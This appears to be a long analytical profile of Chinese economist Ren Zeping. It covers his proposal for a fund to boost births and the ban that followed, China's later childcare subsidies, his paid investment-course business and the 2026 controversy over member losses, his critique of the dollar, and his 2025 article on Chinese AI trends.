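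A hashtag quoting Ren's remark about people born in the 1990s and 2000s drew more than 20 million views by Tuesday afternoon. Much of the public anger had little to do with economics, and Weibo users replied that having children was a personal choice. One asked for a fund to compensate people whom the state had forcibly sterilised under the one-child policy. Others resented the transfer from people without children to people with several that the plan would cause if prices rose. An opinion piece in The Paper accused Ren of deliberately making a senseless suggestion to get attention. Ren wrote on Weibo that "we are serious with this suggestion" and that it followed years of research, according to City AM's *Top Chinese economist suggests £230bn plan to boost shrinking population*. He asked for a more rational discussion.

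### The reason for the ban

Weibo's notice cited a "violation of relevant laws and regulations" without specifying which ones. WeChat's notices on the two missing articles cited a breach of rules, also without details. Neither platform's spokesperson answered Time's questions. Global Times' *Sina Weibo bans economist Ren Zeping from posting on its platform* (2022) called the trigger unclear and reported that some users welcomed the ban while others asked what it was for.

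The cause of the ban can only be inferred, but it was very likely the proposal, given the timing and the fact that the missing WeChat articles were the two about the fund. It is much less clear why the proposal gave offence. The reason may have been the demand that the central bank print money, the dismissal of a whole generation, or the size of the uproar. Chinascope reports speculation that Ren had exposed an unspoken belief among Chinese economists that the country's economic model was finished. It does not attribute this theory to anyone by name, and Ren's proposal contained no such claim.

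The ban did no lasting damage to his reach. He has gained almost 2 million Weibo followers since.

### What China has done since

The government began with tax relief. In 2022 it let parents deduct 1,000 yuan a month from taxable income for each child under three, and in 2023 it doubled the amount (陈, 2026, *国务院要求优化面向家庭的财税举措稳人口，专家有何建议？*). In 2025 it introduced national cash payments of 300 yuan a month for each child under three, and from that autumn it made the last year of kindergarten free. Xinhua's *China distributes childcare subsidies to over 25 million babies in 2026* (2026) reports that 25.16 million children receive the payments, at a cost of about 110 billion yuan for the year, most of it from the central government. Health officials also aim to end out-of-pocket hospital charges for childbirth nationwide in 2026.

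Some cities pay far more. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, gives 10,000 yuan for a first child, 50,000 for a second and 100,000 for a third or later one, with the larger sums spread over several years.

Ren's livestream prediction was therefore half right. The state began paying families within a few years, but it paid from its budget and spent about one-eighteenth of what he had asked for. A child who qualifies for the full three years receives 10,800 yuan, less than even the 13,300 yuan implied by the single-payment reading of his plan.

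Births have kept falling, apart from a small rise to 9.54 million in 2024, and reached 7.92 million in 2025, the lowest since records began in 1949. Ren's alarm was justified, and even his baseline of 10 million births a year without the fund was too optimistic. Part of the decline comes from a fall in the number of potential mothers. Liang Jianzhang calculates in *中国如何维持800万的出生人口？* (梁, 2026) that the number of women aged 20 to 39 fell by more than 14 million between 2020 and 2025. But that is a drop of only about 8%, while births fell by a third, and most of the rest of the decline reflects women having fewer children. With the present number of women, a fertility rate of 1.0 produces about 8 million births a year, so Ren's target of 15 million would now require a rate of nearly 1.9.

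The 2025 figure came too early to show whether paying parents works, because the government first promised national childcare subsidies that March and couples had conceived nearly all of the year's babies by early April. The fall from 2024 also looks steeper than the trend because 2024 was a Year of the Dragon, which many families consider lucky for a birth. The 2026 total will be the first useful evidence of the payments' effect, but only for small payments. If there is a threshold, as the Hubei experiment suggests, 300 yuan a month may be below it.

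Patricia Thornton's *Why Xi’s Pro-Natalist Turn is Failing* raises a deeper objection to Ren's plan. She argues that decades of the one-child policy, together with market competition, taught Chinese families to concentrate their resources on one child, and that the state is much better at preventing births than at supporting them. If so, families might spend some of the extra money on more tutoring without having more children. Ren's diagnosis that cost is the main problem barely accounts for this possibility.

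Other advocates of subsidies have moved closer to Ren's figures. Liang now proposes about 200,000 yuan per child, which would cost roughly 2 trillion yuan a year, and notes that China spends slightly more than that on tax rebates for exporters. The demographer Huang Wenzheng, in an interview with the magazine 南风窗, *黄文政：生养小孩也是工作，该有体面收入* (2026), says that the total subsidy per child would have to be 20 to 50 times larger to stabilise births, which means 216,000 to 540,000 yuan. He suggests funding this with long-term government bonds or by printing money.

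## Zeping Macro and his commentary on AI

Ren was still Soochow's chief economist when Weibo banned him in January 2022, and he probably left the firm later that year. The Phoenix columnist writes that Ren has held no post at a financial institution since 2022. But in July 2026 the *National Business Daily* listed a later post as chief economist of Zhongyuan Bank, and in a brief report that October it described the post as current. Both accounts could be right if the bank post was little more than a title.

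Soochow Securities said in 2021 that Ren was a specially engaged economist, not an employee, and took no part in its research reports, according to The Paper. The securities industry's public register shows no registration for him after he left Founder Securities in December 2017. It lists him at Guosen Securities from 2007 to 2009, before he joined the DRC, so he was returning to the industry in 2014.

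### The business

Zeping Macro is a brand and a WeChat account. The company behind it, Haize Zaiwu Information Technology (Tianjin), was founded on 29 January 2021, seven weeks before Soochow confirmed Ren's appointment. It has registered capital of 200,000 yuan and owns several "Zeping Macro" trademarks, according to the news site Jiemian. Ren is not a shareholder; his sister holds 1% and another person holds 99%. A separate Beijing company runs a second WeChat account, Zeping Macro Outlook (泽平宏观展望). Ren's own publicity dates the brand to 2014, earlier than the paperwork for either account.

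Ren writes articles for WeChat, posts on Weibo and Toutiao, and makes videos and livestreams for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. He had nearly 3.9 million followers on Douyin in July 2026, and FintecDaily put his Toutiao following at 1.88 million in October. Adding his Weibo followers brings the total to about 11.3 million, though many of them are probably the same people. His publicity claims more than 35 million subscriptions across all platforms, according to 蓝鲸新闻's *任泽平团队回应解散会员群，年内VIP收入超2600万，有学员受舆情影响退款* (2026).

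His main product is a membership at 2,980 yuan a year, which includes 100 video lessons, two private livestreams a month and priority booking for events. Cheaper courses start at 59 yuan. He has also offered a business school membership for 48,000 yuan and a "private board" for 120,000, with ten company visits a year, investment forums and dinners. His 2026 study tours have included Nvidia and makers of humanoid robots. A ten-day trip to the United States in 2025, on AI and Warren Buffett's approach to investing, cost six figures.

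According to third-party data, he sold more than 8,800 of the annual memberships on Douyin between January and mid-July 2026. At list price, those sales come to about 26 million yuan, compared with the 15 million yuan a year that Evergrande reportedly paid him. The comparison slightly favors the business because the 26 million is revenue before refunds, staff costs and the platform's share, but it also excludes all other products and platforms.

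Ren has also endorsed a hair-care brand. Its advertising promised to prevent hair loss, but its official filing covered only cleaning and oil control. In January 2024 a related company was fined 80,000 yuan for false advertising, according to a Phoenix commentary.

### Paid by an audience

Brokerages pay for research because fund managers reward them for it with trading commissions. These clients hear from dozens of analysts, compare their records and vote in the annual rankings, so an analyst who is wrong too often loses standing, as Ren did after 2016. But being paid by a brokerage also biases analysts. Brokerages earn more when clients trade and when companies sell shares, and their analysts rarely recommend selling.

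Ren now depends on thousands of small payments that customers make in advance. Few of these customers have the time or the data to check his record. The Phoenix commentary observes that moderate opinions go unread online while extreme ones spread, which rewards exaggeration. People most want courses about shares when shares are rising, so an optimist will tend to recruit the most members shortly before a fall. One member told The Paper that they had owned no shares before following Ren, joined in June 2026, bought heavily in July and lost about 30%.

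Because members can get refunds, a bad forecast can cost Ren some fees, but these are small compared with what his members can lose in the market. Several members who asked for their money back in July got it quickly. Members can cancel Ren's "lifetime" membership, which lasts ten years, within three months without a penalty, though they pay for the days and gifts they have used, including 700 yuan for an ornamental bull. After three months, the business also keeps 20% of the balance.

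### The "tech bull" and the lost badge

By his own account, Ren announced a "confidence bull" and a "tech bull" in September 2024, and encouraged investors again during the tariff war of April 2025 and the US war with Iran in March 2026. His 2024 call did well. The Shanghai Composite was near 2,700 in the middle of that September and ended the month above 3,300, after the government announced a support package. On 13 July 2026 it stood at 3,913.79, even after a fall that day erased its gains for the year. That was about 45% above its mid-September 2024 level and 17% above its level at the end of that month.

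His commentary was much less useful in the summer of 2026. On 8 June he called the market's dip a "golden pit", meaning a bargain, and on 6 July he called it a chance to get on board. 金融界's *在“学员爆仓亏损1000多万”一事不断发酵之后，任泽平终于正面回应* (2026) counted more than 15 public posts in favour of technology shares between 1 June and 15 July. The market fell on 13 July, and memory-chip makers did especially badly. In a screenshot that spread online, a member of Ren's "VIP group 30" claimed to have lost more than 10 million yuan on two of these companies after borrowing money to buy their shares because of the "tech bull".

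Ren published four responses in four days. He said the member had joined on 1 July, had attended a first class on 8 July and had been able to trade on credit since 2024. He also said he never recommends individual shares and had warned at least a hundred times in half a year against borrowing. The dates suggest that the course did not teach this person to borrow. They are weak evidence about Ren's influence, because he had been promoting the "tech bull" to the public for almost two years. His team also closed the VIP chat groups around 15 July. An assistant blamed scam links and false information, while critics thought Ren wanted to avoid complaints about the losses.

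It is harder to say whether Ren was giving investment advice. One member said the classes usually discuss sectors but narrow the choice so far that they amount to indirect recommendations. Neither company behind his accounts appears on the securities regulator's May 2026 list of 76 licensed advisers. Lawyers told The Paper that a disclaimer does not settle the matter, because courts and regulators look at what a service does in practice, and that persistent advice on a sector can count as investment advice. One lawyer thought members could reclaim their fees but had almost no chance of recovering trading losses, since they had chosen to borrow. None of the lawyers had a court ruling or a regulator's finding about Ren to rely on.

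Ren stayed optimistic. On 20 July he listed purchases by state-backed funds, looser monetary policy and share buybacks, and declared that dawn had arrived. In 2014 he had also treated state support as the main reason to buy. On 22 September he announced that it was time to start being optimistic. Another Phoenix report points out that this was odd, because he had been promoting technology and AI shares in July and August. On 23 October, after the market had already rebounded strongly that day, he wrote that it had more or less reached its bottom.

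The next day WeChat stopped the Zeping Macro account from taking new followers, citing a violation. Weibo, Douyin and Toutiao had removed the "economist" label from his profiles. The *National Business Daily* commentator notes that no platform explained why. The Phoenix columnist suggests the reason was either unlicensed share tips or language too strong for the authorities. New rules from eight government departments make the first explanation more plausible, since they require anyone who markets financial products by video or livestream to be a qualified employee of a financial institution. The columnist also notes that earlier bans on Ren ended quickly, and expects the same again. Ren's team went ahead with a members' livestream on 25 October and kept selling the membership.

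Ren has since changed how he is described in his publicity. A notice of 26 November for his year-end forum calls him a famous economist. By 7 December, 泽平宏观展望's *任泽平2027年度预测&泽平宏观校友年度论坛* (2026) was calling him a famous "economic scholar" and a Yale "innovation scholar". The Yale programme is a short course for Chinese entrepreneurs and investors that awards no degree. When he left for it in November, small investors joked that Chinese shares were safe with their most reliable contrary indicator abroad.

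### Against the dollar

Ren also writes about rivalry with the United States, in a harsher tone than he uses for Chinese policy. In an essay from his time at Soochow, partly translated by China Banking News, he attacks the "hegemony of the US dollar". He argues that American political, economic and military strength made the dollar dominant, and that Washington uses this position to print money, impose sanctions and freeze assets. Other countries then import inflation, he says, and their dollar reserves lose value. He thinks those strengths are weakening because the United States has lost industry, borrowed heavily and become more unequal, a decline he calls "the twilight of the empire".

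He proposes a gradual remedy in which China first settles more of its trade in yuan, then encourages foreigners to invest and borrow in the currency, hold it in reserve and use it to price goods. He also says China should hold fewer dollar assets and put more of its reserves into strategic resources and buying high-tech companies.

The complaint about sanctions is serious, and a government that fears having its reserves frozen has good reason to diversify. The remedy is less convincing, because foreigners will hold large reserves in a currency only if they can move money in and out freely, and China restricts this. Ren wants to promote the yuan while protecting the country's "foreign exchange and financial security", which in practice means keeping many of these restrictions. He also counts the American trade deficit purely as a weakness, although it is one way the rest of the world obtains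 dollars.

### The *China Daily* article

Ren's most substantial English-language piece on AI is a 2025 article for *China Daily*, a state-owned newspaper. It appeared between 28 May, when a DeepSeek model he discusses was released, and mid-September, by which time his account on the NetEase portal carried the text. In 2020 he had listed AI as one item of "new infrastructure". In the 2025 article, he argued that Chinese companies had shifted from competing on the size of their models to competing on their usefulness.

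He begins with large language models, the programs behind chatbots. He writes that hundreds of Chinese models once competed but that six firms now dominate: Alibaba, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Tencent, StepFun and Zhipu AI. He was right about the consolidation, but he left out Moonshot AI. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) treats as a leading example of Chinese technical strength. Yicai's *China’s Open, Application-Focused AI Framework Is Winning Over Global Enterprises* (2026) names four important releases from that summer, one from Moonshot and the others from three firms on Ren's list, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now called Z.AI).

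His second claim was that agents were "replacing apps as the new interface", so that people would give instructions to one program instead of switching among dozens. The Wire China's *China's AI Agents Arrive* (2025) explains that a chatbot answers a request, while an agent breaks a complex task into steps and carries them out. A year after Ren's claim, companies were starting to build this. Caixin's *Chinese Smartphone-Makers Bet on AI Agents* (2026) reports that Honor, StepFun and Nubia showed phones in Shanghai in July 2026 whose agents can book tickets and arrange travel. But these agents still rely on apps, which they operate on the user's behalf. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Tech Firms Pitch AI Agents as the Future of Smartphones* describes the companies as still racing to bring such phones to market. Ren was right about the direction of the change but wrong to describe it as already under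 way. He also saw that whoever owns the agent decides which services get the customers. That gives the owners of popular apps a strong reason to resist.

Ren is least careful about "embodied AI", meaning AI that controls a physical machine. His driving example is sound, since BYD had begun to put advanced driver assistance in its cheapest cars, though a driver still has to supervise it. He writes that humanoid robots are already "a necessity" in structured industrial settings, but in the next sentence he makes the much more modest and believable claim that they are taking their "first steps" towards wider commercial use.

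The most technical part of the article is about how models improve. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, for how its prediction error falls as developers make it larger and give it more to read. A common version is

error = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training text, and the other terms are constants. The exponents are around 0.3, so doubling the parameters cuts the middle term by only about a fifth. Returns diminish even when the law holds perfectly. If good text runs out, as Ren expects by 2028, D stops growing and the last term stops shrinking.

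Ren concludes that progress will come increasingly from post-training, in which developers train the finished model further on particular tasks, often by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). His example is DeepSeek's R1-0528, which he ranks level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and "GPT-o1" (OpenAI's o1). OpenAI had already released a stronger successor, o3, so the comparison makes DeepSeek look closer to the leading models than it was. Post-training has become very important, but Chinese firms also kept building larger models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. This doesn't refute Ren, because a company may well pay for a larger model even when each increase in size brings a smaller gain.

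He also expected demand for inference, the computing needed to run a finished model, to grow to as much as 4.5 times that for training. He gives no source for the figure and does not say which companies or year it covers, so it is hard to test. The general point is sensible, because training happens once per model while every use needs inference, and an agent may run its model many times to finish one task.

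All this requires chips, and Ren is franker about China's difficulties with them. US export controls limit sales to China of the most advanced GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. Ren writes that companies can stockpile foreign chips for a while, but in the long run China must make its own. He describes Huawei's Ascend 910C as approaching world-class performance. Its rated speed was roughly a third that of Nvidia's best chip at the time. A buyer can make up for slower chips by linking more of them together, which uses more electricity, but only if factories can produce enough chips. Ren does not discuss how many chips Huawei could make, which matters at least as much to his case for self-reliance as their speed.

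Ren mentions governance once in the article, when he says that managing scarce training data will require it. He does not discuss the safety of AI systems. An article of this length on industry trends doesn't show whether he has views on safety, but it understates how large a part governance played in China's AI policy. In July 2026 the country launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and Chatham House argues that the government is using the success of Chinese models to gain influence over global rules.

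For his paying audience, Ren discusses AI mainly as an investment. His talk at the forum on 19 December is titled "AI is not a trend but a tsunami", and he will share the stage with Yuan Jinhui, founder of the AI computing company SiliconFlow. The notice promises answers on which AI applications will take off and which company will be the next Nvidia. It also promises to explain how the housing market will split between a strong fifth and a weak four-fifths, and whether a home is still worth buying.
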